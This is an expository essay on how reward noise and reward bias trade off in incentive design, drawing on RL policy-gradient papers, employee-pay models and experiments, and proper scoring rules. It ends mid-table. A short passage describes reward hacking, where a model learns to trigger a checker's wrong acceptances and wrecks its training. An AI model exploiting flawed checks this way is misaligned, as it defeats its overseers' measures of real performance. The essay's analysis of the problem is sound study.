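# Reward noise and correct incentives: when a biased but steadier reward works better

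## What a reward pays on average and how much it varies

The average of a reward scheme is what a given behaviour earns per attempt over many attempts, and the scatter is how far a single reward tends to fall from that average. The average determines whether the behaviour the designer wants is also the one that earns the most. Even when it is, the rewards can vary so widely that a worker or a machine learning model learns little from them, or that a person wants extra pay to accept the variation.

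Suppose a worker labels 100 photographs a day for an employer who values each correct label at 50 cents. Checking all 100 would cost too much, so each evening the employer checks one label at random and pays $50 if it is correct and nothing if it is wrong. A careful worker, who gets 90% of labels right on average, earns an average of $45 a day, the same as if the employer paid 50 cents for every correct label. A careless worker with 60% accuracy averages $30. Being careful therefore raises average pay by $15, which is also the value of the extra correct labels to the employer.

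That makes the scheme a *correct incentive*, meaning a reward whose expected value is highest for the behaviour the designer wants. Yet the careful worker earns nothing one day in ten, despite being equally careful every day. *Reward noise* is this variation in reward when behaviour stays the same. Its standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is $15 for the careful worker and about $24.50 for the careless one.

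Now suppose the employer drops the draw and runs all 100 labels through a program that accepts every correct label and 60% of the wrong ones, then pays 50 cents for each accepted label. The careful worker averages $48 and the careless one $42, and both can count on getting within a few dollars of their average. *Bias* is the gap between what a reward pays on average and what it should pay, here $3 too much for the careful worker and $12 too much for the careless one. The program's count is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the employer cares about.

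Bias damages an incentive only to the extent that it differs between behaviours. If the program had overpaid both kinds of work by $12, the employer would have lost money, but the worker would have had the same reason to take care. Because the overpayment was unequal, taking care earns the worker an extra $6 a day instead of $15.

### Signal and noise in the same variance

Someone who sees only the pay slips cannot separate the effect of care from the effect of the draw. Suppose the worker is careful on half of all days and careless on the other half, and write R for the day's reward and a for the behaviour. The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability theory, splits the variance of R into two parts:

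Var(R) = E[Var(R | a)] + Var(E[R | a])

The first term, the noise, is the variance of pay among days of one kind, averaged over the two kinds. The second, the *reward spread*, is the variance of expected pay across behaviours. It is the signal because only this part depends on which behaviour is better. Under the one-label draw, the noise is the average of 225 and 600, or 412.5. The spread is 7.5² = 56.25, because $45 and $30 are each $7.50 from their midpoint. The signal is therefore 12% of the total variance. If the employer draws ten labels and pays $5 for each correct one, the spread is still 56.25, but the noise falls to 41.25 and the signal's share rises to 58%.

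The split between noise and spread depends on what one counts as the behaviour. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, applies the identity to a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and holds fixed the chain of reasoning before the answer. If a chain leads to the right answer with probability p, the noise is the average of p(1 − p) and the spread is the variance of p across chains. *EasyPPO* (2026) splits the output partway through, so everything the model writes afterwards counts towards the noise, though much of that noise comes from the model itself. The paper also uses the total variance, which is easy to measure, as an upper limit on the average noise, since neither term can be negative.

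Both papers concern policy-gradient methods, which sample outputs from a model (the *policy*, seen as a probability distribution over outputs), score them, and adjust the model to make the better-scored outputs more likely. The gradient is the direction of change that raises expected reward fastest, and each adjustment relies on an estimate of it from a finite sample. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) calls such an estimate unbiased when its average over samples equals the true gradient, and notes that its variance can be high.

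Researchers use "reward variance" for either half of the identity, and sometimes for the sum. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use it for the spread of scores across the outputs a policy is likely to produce. They want this spread to be high because too little of it slows learning, and they warn in a footnote against confusing it with the variance of gradient estimates. A reader who takes "reward variance" to mean noise will want it low, which is the opposite of what they advise.

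In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each task several times and trained it on the tasks where its rewards varied most. This variance combines differences in how well the model played with randomness in the environment. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has no randomness in its moves, so all the variance came from differences in play, and it was a good guide to which tasks to train on. Training only on the top quarter of tasks by variance gave a 21.1% success rate, against 11.0% for the bottom quarter. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid, they deliberately added noise. Selecting by variance kept a clear advantage while the randomness of the moves was 50% or below, but the advantage disappeared at 80 to 100%, because slipping inflated the variance of rewards however well the model played.

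Researchers can sometimes isolate an AI judge's noise directly. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) compares a judge's scores across variants with the same meaning. The true reward is the same for all of them, so any spread in the scores is judge error. This error corrupts training when it is large relative to the differences in true reward among the responses being compared.

### The break-even sample size

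A noisy reward and a biased one both miss the right figure, and squared error puts the two misses on one scale. Suppose an unbiased measurement has variance s². The average of n independent measurements then has an expected squared error of s²/n. A rival with bias b and variance t² has b² + t²/n, because averaging wears down its noise and leaves its bias where it was. The unbiased measurement wins once s²/n is the smaller of the two, which happens when

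n > (s² − t²) / b²

With s² = 1, t² = 0.1 and b = 0.1 the threshold is 0.9/0.01, or 90.

| Measurements averaged | Squared error, unbiased | Squared error, biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| 90 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |
| 900 | 0.0011 | 0.0101 |

The threshold is inversely proportional to the square of the bias b. Halving b to 0.05 raises the threshold to 360, and tripling b to 0.3 lowers it to 10. A biased measurement that is also noisier than the unbiased one is never the better choice.

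For the photograph labels, the true difference between careful and careless pay is $15. With one day of each kind, the one-label draw estimates this difference without bias and with a variance of 225 + 600 = 825. The program's estimate averages $6, a bias of $9, with a variance of about 4. The draw has the lower mean squared error when the number of days of each kind exceeds (825 − 4)/81, which is slightly more than 10. It is therefore the more accurate of the two from eleven days of each kind onwards, even though it sometimes pays a careful worker nothing.

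Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues prove a result of the same form for REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient method, in *On Training in Imagination* (2026). With K sampled attempts, the squared error of the estimated gradient equals the variance of a single attempt's estimate divided by K, plus the squared bias of the gradient. The gradient's bias depends on how the reward's bias changes as the policy changes, so a reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere adds nothing to it, just as a flat overpayment doesn't change the worker's incentive. Reward noise that averages zero adds no bias to the gradient estimate, but it adds a variance term that is at most proportional to the noise variance and shrinks as K grows.

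The proof assumes that the noise at each step is independent of the noise at other steps and of what the agent has done. An inspector who is harsh for a whole afternoon violates that assumption, so averaging the afternoon's checks reduces the noise much less than the formula predicts.

Timor and colleagues also consider how to spend a fixed budget on reward labels. If a label costs c per attempt and has noise variance σ²(c), the budget buys fewer attempts as c rises, and their limit on the added variance is proportional to c × σ²(c). The designer should therefore make that product small. If doubling the price cuts the noise variance by more than half, the most accurate labels are the best buy. If it cuts the variance by less than half, many cheap labels are better, and if it cuts it by exactly half, the choice makes no difference. Cheap labels are also better if part of the noise remains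 at any price. This analysis counts only the cost of labelling, so when the attempts themselves are expensive to generate, the case for many cheap labels is weaker than the product suggests.

### What noise costs

A learning system needs more samples when its reward is noisier. To tell careful from careless work by pay alone, with a standard error no larger than half the $15 gap, it needs 15 days of each kind of work under the one-label draw and two under the ten-label draw. Noise has no other drawback for the system, because a training method that maximises expected reward does not penalise variation itself.

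Variable pay also has a drawback for people who know the scheme perfectly. A *risk-averse* person prefers a certain payment to an uncertain one with the same average. *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics prize, gives a standard model. The employer's benefit equals some function of the worker's effort, plus random noise. The worker values a payment at its expected amount minus ½ × r × its variance, where r measures risk aversion. To keep the worker from taking a steadier job, the employer has to raise average pay by the amount subtracted, which is called the *risk premium*. With r at 0.02, the premium for careful work is $2.25 a day under the one-label draw and about 23 cents under the ten-label draw. In this model, checking more labels per day reduces the daily premium, but working more days does not,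 because the variances of independent days add up.

If r is zero, the premium disappears. A worker with enough money could then pay the employer a fixed fee, keep the entire benefit, including the noise, and choose the most efficient level of effort. Noise of this kind doesn't affect whether the incentive is correct. It adds a cost because someone dislikes bearing it, so the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the same prize, advises that pay should depend less on measured performance when effort is harder to observe.

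People can also misread what a scheme rewards. A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster according to how well a stated probability matched what happened. A *proper scoring rule* is one whose expected payment is highest when the forecaster reports their true belief. The payment still varies, because an event that someone correctly gave a 70% chance may or may not happen. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, tested a proper scoring rule that pays in chances of winning a prize. When participants had full information on the incentives, error rates exceeded 40% and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. Truth-telling was most common when the experimenters withheld the numerical details of the incentives.

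Their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular ways of paying for stated beliefs discourage truthful reports in practice. The 2020 experiment varied the information but not the noise, so it is not evidence that noise caused the misreading. But noise does make the misreading harder to correct, because a participant whose payments vary widely can hardly tell from a handful of them that a false report was costing money.

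Some people also quit when their pay varies. Cameron and Meuris (2026), in *The perils of pay variability*, matched a survey of 711 truck drivers at one US company to their pay records. The average driver earned $1,049 a week, with a standard deviation from week to week of $282. Within six months, 188 of them had left. A driver whose pay varied by one standard deviation more than a colleague's was 13.6% more likely to leave, after adjustment for average pay, mileage and performance, among other things. Better pay elsewhere is unlikely to explain this, because the leavers with highly variable pay had been earning about 13% above the median for truck drivers in their state.

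The link was weaker among drivers who drew more of their pay from performance incentives. This fits the distinction between spread and noise, since pay that varies with one's own driving should be easier to tolerate than pay that varies with cancelled loads. The support is thin, though, because the study is correlational and incentives made up only about 3% of the average paycheck.

### A bias that grows

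The break-even formula treats b as a constant, which is reasonable for a thermometer, but the bias in a reward can change because the person or model being rewarded can respond to the error. Over some weeks, the careless worker may notice which wrong labels the program accepts and make only those. All 100 labels then pass, and the incentive favors careless work, which earns $50 a day against $48 for careful work. The bias in the pay difference rises from $9 to $17 and the break-even falls from eleven days to three, so a threshold based on the first day's bias overstates how long the steadier scheme remains better. The worker can't exploit the one-label draw in this way as long as the employer's own check is sound.

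Timor and colleagues distinguish their zero-mean noise from this problem, and cite research in which the gap between a learned reward and the true one widens as a policy optimises harder against the learned reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of automated checkers in *Checking the Checkers* and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may stall or wreck its training, sometimes even when they are rare at the start.

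## Employee pay: distorted measures against noisy ones

An employer who wants to pay for performance often has two imperfect measures to choose from. A school could pay teachers according to how their pupils fare ten years later, which is close to what the school cares about but depends heavily on luck. It could also pay according to this year's test scores, which are steadier, but teachers can raise them by drilling test technique. In papers from 1992 and 2002, the economist George Baker developed a model of such choices that puts the harm from noise and the harm from measuring the wrong thing on the same scale. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) restates the model and extends it to two periods.

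### Distortion as an angle

The worker divides effort among several activities, and the vector a lists the effort spent on each. The vector f lists what a unit of each activity is worth to the employer, so the work is worth f·a in total, the sum of each activity's effort times its worth. The performance measure is g·a plus noise with mean zero and variance σ², where g lists how much a unit of each activity changes the measure. The wage is s + b × measure, where s is a fixed salary and b is a bonus rate. The burden of effort on the worker is |a|²/2, half the sum of the squared efforts, so each further unit of an activity adds more burden than the last.

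As in the Royal Swedish Academy's model, the risk premium is ½r times the variance of pay, which is b²σ² under this contract. The job is therefore worth

s + b(g·a) − |a|²/2 − ½rb²σ²

A little more effort on activity i earns the worker bgᵢ per unit and costs aᵢ per unit. The worker adds effort until the two are equal, so a = bg. Changing the bonus rate b changes how hard the worker works but not the mix of activities, which depends only on g. If drilling raises test scores, doubling the bonus rate doubles both drilling and teaching.

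The total surplus is the employer's value minus the cost of effort and the risk premium. The wage itself drops out, because the employer pays exactly what the worker receives. Substituting a = bg gives

surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²(|g|² + rσ²)

The surplus peaks where its slope in b, f·g − b(|g|² + rσ²), is zero. The best bonus rate and the surplus it produces are therefore

b = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

surplus = (f·g)² / (2(|g|² + rσ²))

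Baker measures distortion by the angle θ between f and g, using the identity f·g = |f||g|cos θ. At zero degrees, every activity moves the measure in proportion to its value. At 90 degrees, a bonus based on the measure produces nothing of value. The best bonus rate falls as the angle grows, because each unit of bonus produces less value, and as the noise grows, because each unit of bonus requires a larger risk premium.

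### When the steadier measure wins

Suppose f and g both have length 1. The surplus is then cos²θ / (2(1 + rσ²)), and a perfect measure would yield ½. A noiseless but distorted measure yields cos²θ/2, and an undistorted but noisy one yields 1/(2(1 + rσ²)). Since 1/cos²θ equals 1 + tan²θ, the distorted measure does better when

tan²θ < rσ²

Suppose a school gains 1 from each unit of teaching a teacher does and nothing from each unit of drilling. Test scores rise by 0.87 per unit of teaching and 0.5 per unit of drilling, so the angle between the scores and the school's goal is 30 degrees. If the scores have no noise, the best bonus rate is 0.87. The teacher then does 0.75 units of teaching and 0.43 of drilling, and the surplus is 0.375, a quarter less than with a perfect measure.

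An undistorted but noisy measure gives the same surplus as the test scores when rσ² is 1/3. Its best bonus rate is then 0.75, which produces the same 0.75 units of teaching but no drilling. The test scores lead the teacher to waste effort worth 0.094 on drilling, and the noisy measure carries a risk premium of 0.094. In general, for a given amount of useful effort, the loss is proportional to tan²θ under the distorted measure and, with the same constant, to rσ² under the noisy one, so the two break even when rσ² equals tan²θ.

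| Angle θ | Surplus lost with a noiseless measure | rσ² above which it beats an undistorted noisy one |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 3% | 0.03 |
| 20° | 12% | 0.13 |
| 30° | 25% | 0.33 |
| 45° | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60° | 75% | 3.00 |

If the employer can average n independent readings of the same work, the noise variance falls to σ²/n, and the undistorted measure is better once n exceeds rσ²/tan²θ. With rσ² at 3 and an angle of 30 degrees, the two measures are equally good at nine readings. This threshold resembles the break-even sample size for squared error, except that tan²θ replaces the squared bias and the worker's risk aversion, r, multiplies the noise variance. For a worker with r = 0, the undistorted measure is better however noisy it is.

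The angle is hard to know in advance. Test scores may track learning closely in a school that pays no bonus, because nobody there has much reason to drill. The vector g also covers activities that workers have not yet taken up, and a bonus gives them a reason to start. Baker uses this to explain why measures that look informative get worse once employers base pay on them. Kaarbøe and Olsen add that removing the bonus may not remove the drilling, since good scores can also bring a teacher a raise or a better post. In their extended model, if career concerns already push workers too far towards one kind of task, a bonus measure distorted in the opposite direction can even produce more surplus than an undistorted one.

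The model predicts that bonus rates fall as noise rises. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, points out that the standard test of this prediction is whether incentive pay is lower in more uncertain environments, and that the evidence mostly fails to show it. This is less damaging to the model than it seems, because the prediction holds f and g fixed. If effort is also worth more in uncertain settings, the numerator of the bonus formula rises along with the denominator.

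### Halving the commission of gig workers

Butschek, González Amor and colleagues (2021), in *Motivating Gig Workers*, tested a steadier pay scheme at Zalon, an online styling service owned by the fashion retailer Zalando. Zalon's freelance stylists put together outfits for clients, who pay for the items they keep and return the rest for free. A stylist normally earned 15% of the value of the items kept. If the client returned everything, the stylist earned nothing, however much care they had put into the order.

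All 202 stylists who started work in Germany between October 2016 and August 2017 took part, without knowing they were in an experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 102 to the usual commission. The other 100 received 7.5% of sales plus €6.50 for every order the client confirmed, even if the client later returned everything. Each stylist stayed on the assigned scheme for the first two calendar months.

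The two schemes pay the same for an order of about €87. For a given set of orders, halving the commission halves the standard deviation of pay per order, but it also halves the reward for selling more. Butschek and colleagues therefore predicted that stylists on the new scheme would offer more of their time and sell less per order.

On average, neither happened to a detectable degree. Before they started, the stylists had answered a survey about how much they cared about the work itself, for instance whether transforming someone's appearance mattered more to them than earning a lot. But when the researchers split the sample at the median answer, they found that the two halves had reacted in opposite ways.

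| Effect of the steadier scheme | All stylists | Less motivated by the work | More motivated by the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per order | −4% (not significant) | −17% | +10% (p = 0.099) |
| Time slots offered | +1% (not significant) | −45% | +46% (not significant) |
| Share of clients ordering again | −12% (not significant) | −53% | +41% |

The less motivated half sold less, as the standard model predicts when the commission falls. The model allows motivated workers to respond less to that cut, but it doesn't predict the rise in the other half's sales. Butschek and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that tying less of the pay to sales strengthened these stylists' sense of working for their own reasons. The contrast between the halves remained when the researchers controlled for education, wages in other jobs and personality traits such as conscientiousness, so differences in ability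 probably don't explain it. The 10% rise in sales is only marginally significant, and the rise in repeat orders is firmer evidence that these stylists did better work.

The experiment provides little evidence that steadier pay worked as insurance. Its effect on the time stylists offered did not vary detectably with their risk aversion, although the sample was large enough to detect only big effects. These stylists were also unusually willing to take risks. They rated their willingness at 7.6 on average on an 11-point scale, against 6.7 for freelancers and self-employed people in a German national survey, and about nine in ten had another job. In Baker's terms their r was low, so they had little to gain from a lower σ². The new scheme also paid less on average for the same sales, because the researchers had set the €6.50 using data from a summer month when sales were low. The lower average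 wage could have offset any extra work the insurance encouraged.

### Noise at a fixed bonus rate

In Baker's model, the worker chooses effort a = bg, which does not depend on r or σ². With the bonus rate b fixed, the noise is equivalent to a pay cut of ½rb²σ², however hard the worker works. A noisier measure reduces effort only because the employer responds by lowering b.

Cadsby, Song and Zubanov (2017), in *The “Sales Agent” Problem*, show that this does not depend on treating risk as a simple deduction for variance. Suppose effort n earns p per unit and costs c(n) in money, and noise is then added to the total. For any utility function u over net earnings, the worker's best choice satisfies

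(p − c′(n)) × E[u′] = 0

Because more money is always welcome, E[u′] is positive. The equation therefore holds only where p = c′(n), whatever the worker's attitude to risk.

They tested this on 180 students at Zhejiang University in China, who bought certificates as a stand-in for effort. Buying n certificates cost n²/2 units of experimental money, and each certificate earned 10 units on average, so buying ten gave the highest average profit. Each student chose four times, each time with a different kind of noise.

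| Noise in earnings | Variance with n certificates | Average number bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.84 |
| One coin toss adds or subtracts 31.6 | about 1,000 | 9.69 |
| A separate toss pays 20 or 0 for each certificate | 100n | 9.47 |
| One toss pays 20 or 0 for every certificate | 100n² | 7.56 |

With added noise, 154 of the 180 students bought exactly ten certificates, and their choices were unrelated to their stated willingness to take risks. When the variance grew with the number bought, buying fewer did reduce the risk, and more risk-averse students bought fewer. Each extra point of risk aversion on a ten-point scale was associated with 0.38 fewer certificates under separate tosses and 0.95 fewer under the single toss.

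Sales commissions are like the separate tosses, because each additional client is another gamble. Zubanov (2012), in *Risk Aversion and Effort in an Incentive Pay Scheme with Multiplicative Noise*, found the same pattern in an experiment where 85 students did real work. Some of them copied words from a text, with a one-in-four chance of earning 20 cents for each word, and the more risk-averse put in less effort. When Zubanov paid only those who reached at least eight winning words, this link weakened, because people who had been holding back now risked earning nothing.

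Effort can also reduce noise. Under the one-label draw for photographs, careful work makes pay steadier, which lowers the worker's risk premium by $3.75 a day when r is 0.02.

The finding that added noise doesn't change effort also depends on effort having a monetary cost. Cadsby and colleagues describe two experiments by Randolph Sloof and Mirjam van Praag. In the first, participants divided a fixed amount of effort between two paying tasks, so effort on one had a clear cost in lost earnings from the other, and more noise did not change how they divided it. In the second, participants chose how hard to work on a single task, and their effort increased with the noise.

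### Pay that cannot fall below zero

In Baker's model, a bad enough draw can leave the worker owing the employer money. Most employees can't owe money this way. Economists call this *limited liability*, and it changes how noise affects effort. In *Does Improved Information Improve Incentives?*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) study a risk-neutral worker whose pay can't be negative or rise faster than output. Under the best contract, the worker receives nothing until output passes a threshold and then receives all output above it, much like a stock option.

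Extra effort raises pay only if output exceeds the threshold, so the marginal reward for effort equals the probability of exceeding it. Suppose output equals effort plus normally distributed noise, and the threshold is one unit above the worker's expected output. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the worker exceeds the threshold 16% of the time. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the probability drops to 2%, and the worker has hardly any reason to try harder. If the threshold is instead one unit below expected output, the same reduction in noise raises the probability from 84% to 98% and strengthens the incentive.

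Less noise can therefore weaken effort, but Chaigneau and colleagues show that the employer never gains overall by adding noise. The worker gains from good luck but doesn't pay for bad luck, so noise makes the contract more expensive. In one of their examples, noise is spread evenly around zero and the effort cost is proportional to effort squared. Suppose that cost is e²/2 for effort e, and the noise range narrows from ±1.25 to ±1.11. If the employer keeps the threshold at 0.65, effort falls from 0.40 to 0.38, but profit rises from 0.200 to 0.219 because the employer pays out less. If the employer also lowers the threshold to its new best level, 0.56, effort rises to 0.45 and profit to 0.225.

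Reducing noise without adjusting the threshold may therefore lower employees' effort. Chaigneau and colleagues apply this to managers' stock options. Filtering market-wide movements out of the performance measure strengthens a manager's incentives when the share price is well above the options' exercise price and weakens them when it is far below.

A worker who has little hope of reaching the threshold through effort may also gamble. In *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018) model a worker who can freely add noise to output. Any contract in which pay rises at an increasing rate with output then encourages gambling, because a rise in output adds more to pay than an equal fall takes away. For a risk-neutral worker with limited liability, they find that a linear contract is best, since it gives no reason to gamble.

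### Adding risk on purpose

Employers sometimes have a reason to make pay less predictable. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer consider a job with two tasks, where the employer needs a reasonable amount of both. Each worker finds one task easier, and only the worker knows which. Under published linear bonus rates, workers concentrate on their easier task. No such scheme gets both types of worker to work on both tasks, even if the employer lets workers choose among several contracts.

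The alternative is to keep the weights uncertain. The employer announces two bonus schedules, one favouring the first task and the other favouring the second, and commits to picking between them at random after the work is done. Suppose the favoured task pays b per unit of effort and the other pays kb, with k below 1. Leaving measurement error aside, the random pick adds a variance of

¼b²(1 − k)²(a₁ − a₂)²

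to the worker's pay, where a₁ and a₂ are the efforts on the two tasks. This variance disappears when the efforts are equal, so a risk-averse worker has a reason to balance them. The scheme works because the worker can control this noise, unlike the coin toss that added or subtracted 31.6 units in the certificate experiment. It also depends on risk aversion, a trait that causes trouble when the task is to get honest probabilities out of forecasters. A risk-neutral worker would look only at the average weights, which are the same for both tasks, and do the easier one.

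As early as 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict the questions. In 2004 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood proposed assessing health service organisations in England more randomly, because the organisations had been gaming published performance indicators. Ederer and colleagues also discuss the *U.S. News* law school rankings, whose weights were public: 40% for reputation, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' employment and 15% for faculty resources. Some schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students to raise their median entrance scores, or by creating jobs for their own graduates. These cases show that people game transparent schemes, but they don't show that an opaque scheme would have been worth its extra risk.

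For any opaque scheme in the model, a transparent one can produce the same total effort at a lower risk premium. The employer therefore gains from opacity only if the better balance between tasks outweighs the added risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that an opaque scheme outperforms every transparent linear scheme when workers have a private but slight enough preference between the tasks, because a small amount of risk is then enough to even out their efforts. It also does so when workers are very risk-averse and the measures contain little other noise. A transparent scheme is better if the employer already knows which task each worker prefers, if workers are too tolerant of risk to hedge, or if extra effort on one task can largely make up for neglect of the other.

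## Paying forecasters by scoring rule

Under every proper scoring rule, an honest forecast earns the most on average. But each payment depends on a single outcome, and payments vary much more under some rules than under others.

A forecaster reports a probability r, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *quadratic rule* pays 1 − (r − x)². The *logarithmic rule* pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. These logarithms are never positive, so an employer who uses this rule adds a fixed fee.

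Suppose the employer pays $100 times the quadratic score, and the forecaster believes that rain has a 90% chance. An honest report earns $99 if it rains and $19 if it stays dry, for an average of $91 and a standard deviation of $24. A report of 80% earns $96 or $36, for an average of $90. The misreport costs only $1 on average, which is hard to detect when payments vary this much. The forecaster would need 3,600 forecasts of each kind to estimate the difference from payments alone with a standard error of $0.50.

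### Slope and curvature

Let G(p) be the average payment for an honest report when the forecaster's belief is p. It equals 1 − p(1 − p) under the quadratic rule and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) under the logarithmic rule. Both functions are convex, meaning that they curve upwards. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that every proper rule comes from a convex G in this way:

payment = G(r) + G′(r)(x − r)

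This payment is the height at x of the tangent to G at r. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects to be paid the height of that tangent at p. G is convex, so it never falls below its tangents, and the forecaster can't expect more than G(p), which is the expected payment for reporting p.

The event's happening adds G′(r) to the payment. An honest forecaster expects it to happen with probability p, so the variance of the payment is

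p(1 − p) G′(p)²

A small misreport of size d lowers the forecaster's payment by about ½G″(p)d² on average, so the curvature of G determines the size of the loss. The slope of G determines the noise in the payment.

| At a belief of 90% | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Slope G′ | 2p − 1 = 0.8 | ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2.20 |
| Curvature G″ | 2 | 1/(p(1 − p)) = 11.1 |
| Variance of payment | 0.058 | 0.434 |
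| Variance with curvature scaled to 2 | 0.058 | 0.014 |

The logarithmic rule's payments have 7.5 times the variance of the quadratic rule's, but a misreport also costs the forecaster 5.6 times as much. If the employer multiplies the logarithmic payments by 0.18, a misreport costs the same under both rules, and the logarithmic payments have a quarter of the quadratic payments' variance.

The size of this advantage depends on the belief. With curvatures matched at 70%, the quadratic rule has 1.3 times the variance of the logarithmic one, and with curvatures matched at 99% it has 116 times the variance. But matching the rules at 90% leaves the logarithmic rule with a curvature of only 0.72 at 50%, so a forecaster who is unsure about the event has much less reason to be exact.

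### A side payment that depends only on the outcome

The employer can remove most of the variance without changing the incentive. If she subtracts from the payment an amount K(x) that depends on the outcome but not on the report, every report loses the same expected amount, pK(1) + (1 − p)K(0), so the honest report is still the best one. The subtraction changes the slope of G but not its curvature.

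A good choice for K is the score that the employer's own guess would have earned. If she guesses 80%, she subtracts $96 when it rains and $36 when it stays dry, and adds $90 either way. A forecaster who believes and reports 90% now earns $93 when it rains and $73 when it stays dry. The average is still $91, but the standard deviation falls from $24 to $6, which removes 94% of the variance. Detecting the $1 cost of reporting 80% instead of 90% now takes 144 forecasts at each of those two reports, down from 3,600.

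Under the quadratic rule, the side payment reduces the variance whenever the guess is closer to the forecaster's belief than 50% is. A guess of 30% would multiply the variance by 2.25. The employer has to fix her guess before she sees the report, since otherwise K would depend on the report. In reinforcement learning, the same device is called a baseline.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

In the certificate experiment described earlier, noise changed people's choices only when its size depended on what they chose. A scoring rule creates this kind of noise because the slope G′(r) depends on the report. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example with the $100 quadratic rule. A forecaster who believes an event has a 75% chance and reports 75% earns $93.75 if it happens and $43.75 if it doesn't, an average of $81.25. Reporting 50% earns $75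 either way, and a sufficiently risk-averse forecaster prefers that.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that risk-averse forecasters shade their reports of a yes/no event towards 50%, and that more risk-averse ones shade more. The amount has a simple form if the forecaster values a payment z at −e^(−θz), where θ measures risk aversion. Setting the derivative of expected utility to zero gives

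ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(r/(1 − r)) = θG′(r)

When θ is 0.02 per dollar, a forecaster who believes 90% reports 76% under the $100 quadratic rule. The side payment based on the employer's guess of 80% raises the report to 87%, because the payment now varies less around the honest answer. The report is still biased, but towards the employer's guess instead of towards 50%.

Smaller stakes also reduce shading in this model. Under a logarithmic rule with stake b, a forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely reports 75% when θb is 1 and 88% when it is 0.1. But Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that changing the stakes makes no difference if the forecaster's risk aversion is constant relative to the size of the payments.

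They also show that shading can lead to bad decisions when an event has more than two possible outcomes. A firm that takes the reports at face value may fund a project when the forecaster is pessimistic and reject it when the forecaster is more optimistic. This cannot happen with two outcomes, because a forecaster who thinks an outcome is more likely always reports a higher probability for it.

Liu and Saona restore honesty by transforming the payments. Let S be the score from an ordinary proper rule with values between 0 and 1, and measure money in units of the largest payment. The employer pays

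−(1/θ) ln(1 − (1 − e^(−θ))S)

The forecaster's utility from this payment is a linear function of S, so the honest report, which has the highest expected score, also has the highest expected utility. With a maximum of $100 and θ at 0.02 per dollar, a forecaster who believes 75% and reports it now earns either $83 or $24. The forecaster values that gamble as much as a certain $61, while reporting 50% would earn a certain $52.

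The transformation works only if the employer knows θ. If the forecaster in this example is actually indifferent to risk, the best report for a belief of 75% is about 95%. Liu and Saona prove that hardly any rule is proper for every degree of risk aversion. Apart from some freedom in the payments for reports of 0% and 100%, such a rule must either make payments that don't depend on the report or pay one amount if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a smaller amount if it does not. Neither kind gives the forecaster a reason to report an exact probability. Paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, as Danz and colleagues did, avoids the problem in theory.

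### Paying for research

An honest forecaster who has done no research can simply report the base rate. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, ask which rules give the forecaster the most reason to learn more. In their model, someone will flip a coin of unknown bias tomorrow, and the forecaster can test it today at a cost of c per flip. After n flips, one more adds about p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2n²) to the expected payment. The forecaster therefore stops after about

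n = √(p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2c))

Under the logarithmic rule, p(1 − p)G″(p) equals 1, so every coin gets about the same number of flips. Under the quadratic rule, the same expression equals 2p(1 − p), so a coin that lands heads 90% of the time gets 40% fewer flips than a fair one.

To compare rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues scale them to cost the same on average and to pay nothing on average to a forecaster who never flips. When flips are cheap, the forecaster's average error is proportional to an index they calculate from the rule's curvature. The index is 0.253 for the best possible rule, 0.260 for the logarithmic rule and 0.279 for the quadratic rule, so the quadratic rule leaves an error 7% larger than the logarithmic one. Because the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the stakes, the employer would have to pay about a third more to close that gap. But the quadratic rule does better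 if she cares mainly about avoiding very large errors.

In 2010, Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues simulated what a buyer would pay for estimates of a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature (*Mechanism Design for the Truthful Elicitation of Costly Probabilistic Estimates*). The buyer needs a certain precision but does not know the forecasters' costs. Each forecaster states a cost, the one with the lowest gets the job, and the buyer scales the scoring rule to the second-lowest cost. They ran the simulation a million times for each number of forecasters from 2 to 20. The logarithmic rule had the lowest average payment for every number of forecasters and, in a comparison with ten forecasters, the lowest variance.

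Their formulas give the following payments when errors are normally distributed, a unit of precision costs the winner 1 and the runner-up 2, and the buyer needs one unit. The spherical rule divides the probability (or density) given to the actual outcome by the overall size of the forecast distribution. The power rule is a compromise that approaches the logarithmic rule as its parameter k approaches 1 and equals the quadratic rule at k = 2.

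| Rule | Average payment | Standard deviation | Lowest possible payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 6.00 | 6.3 | −10 |
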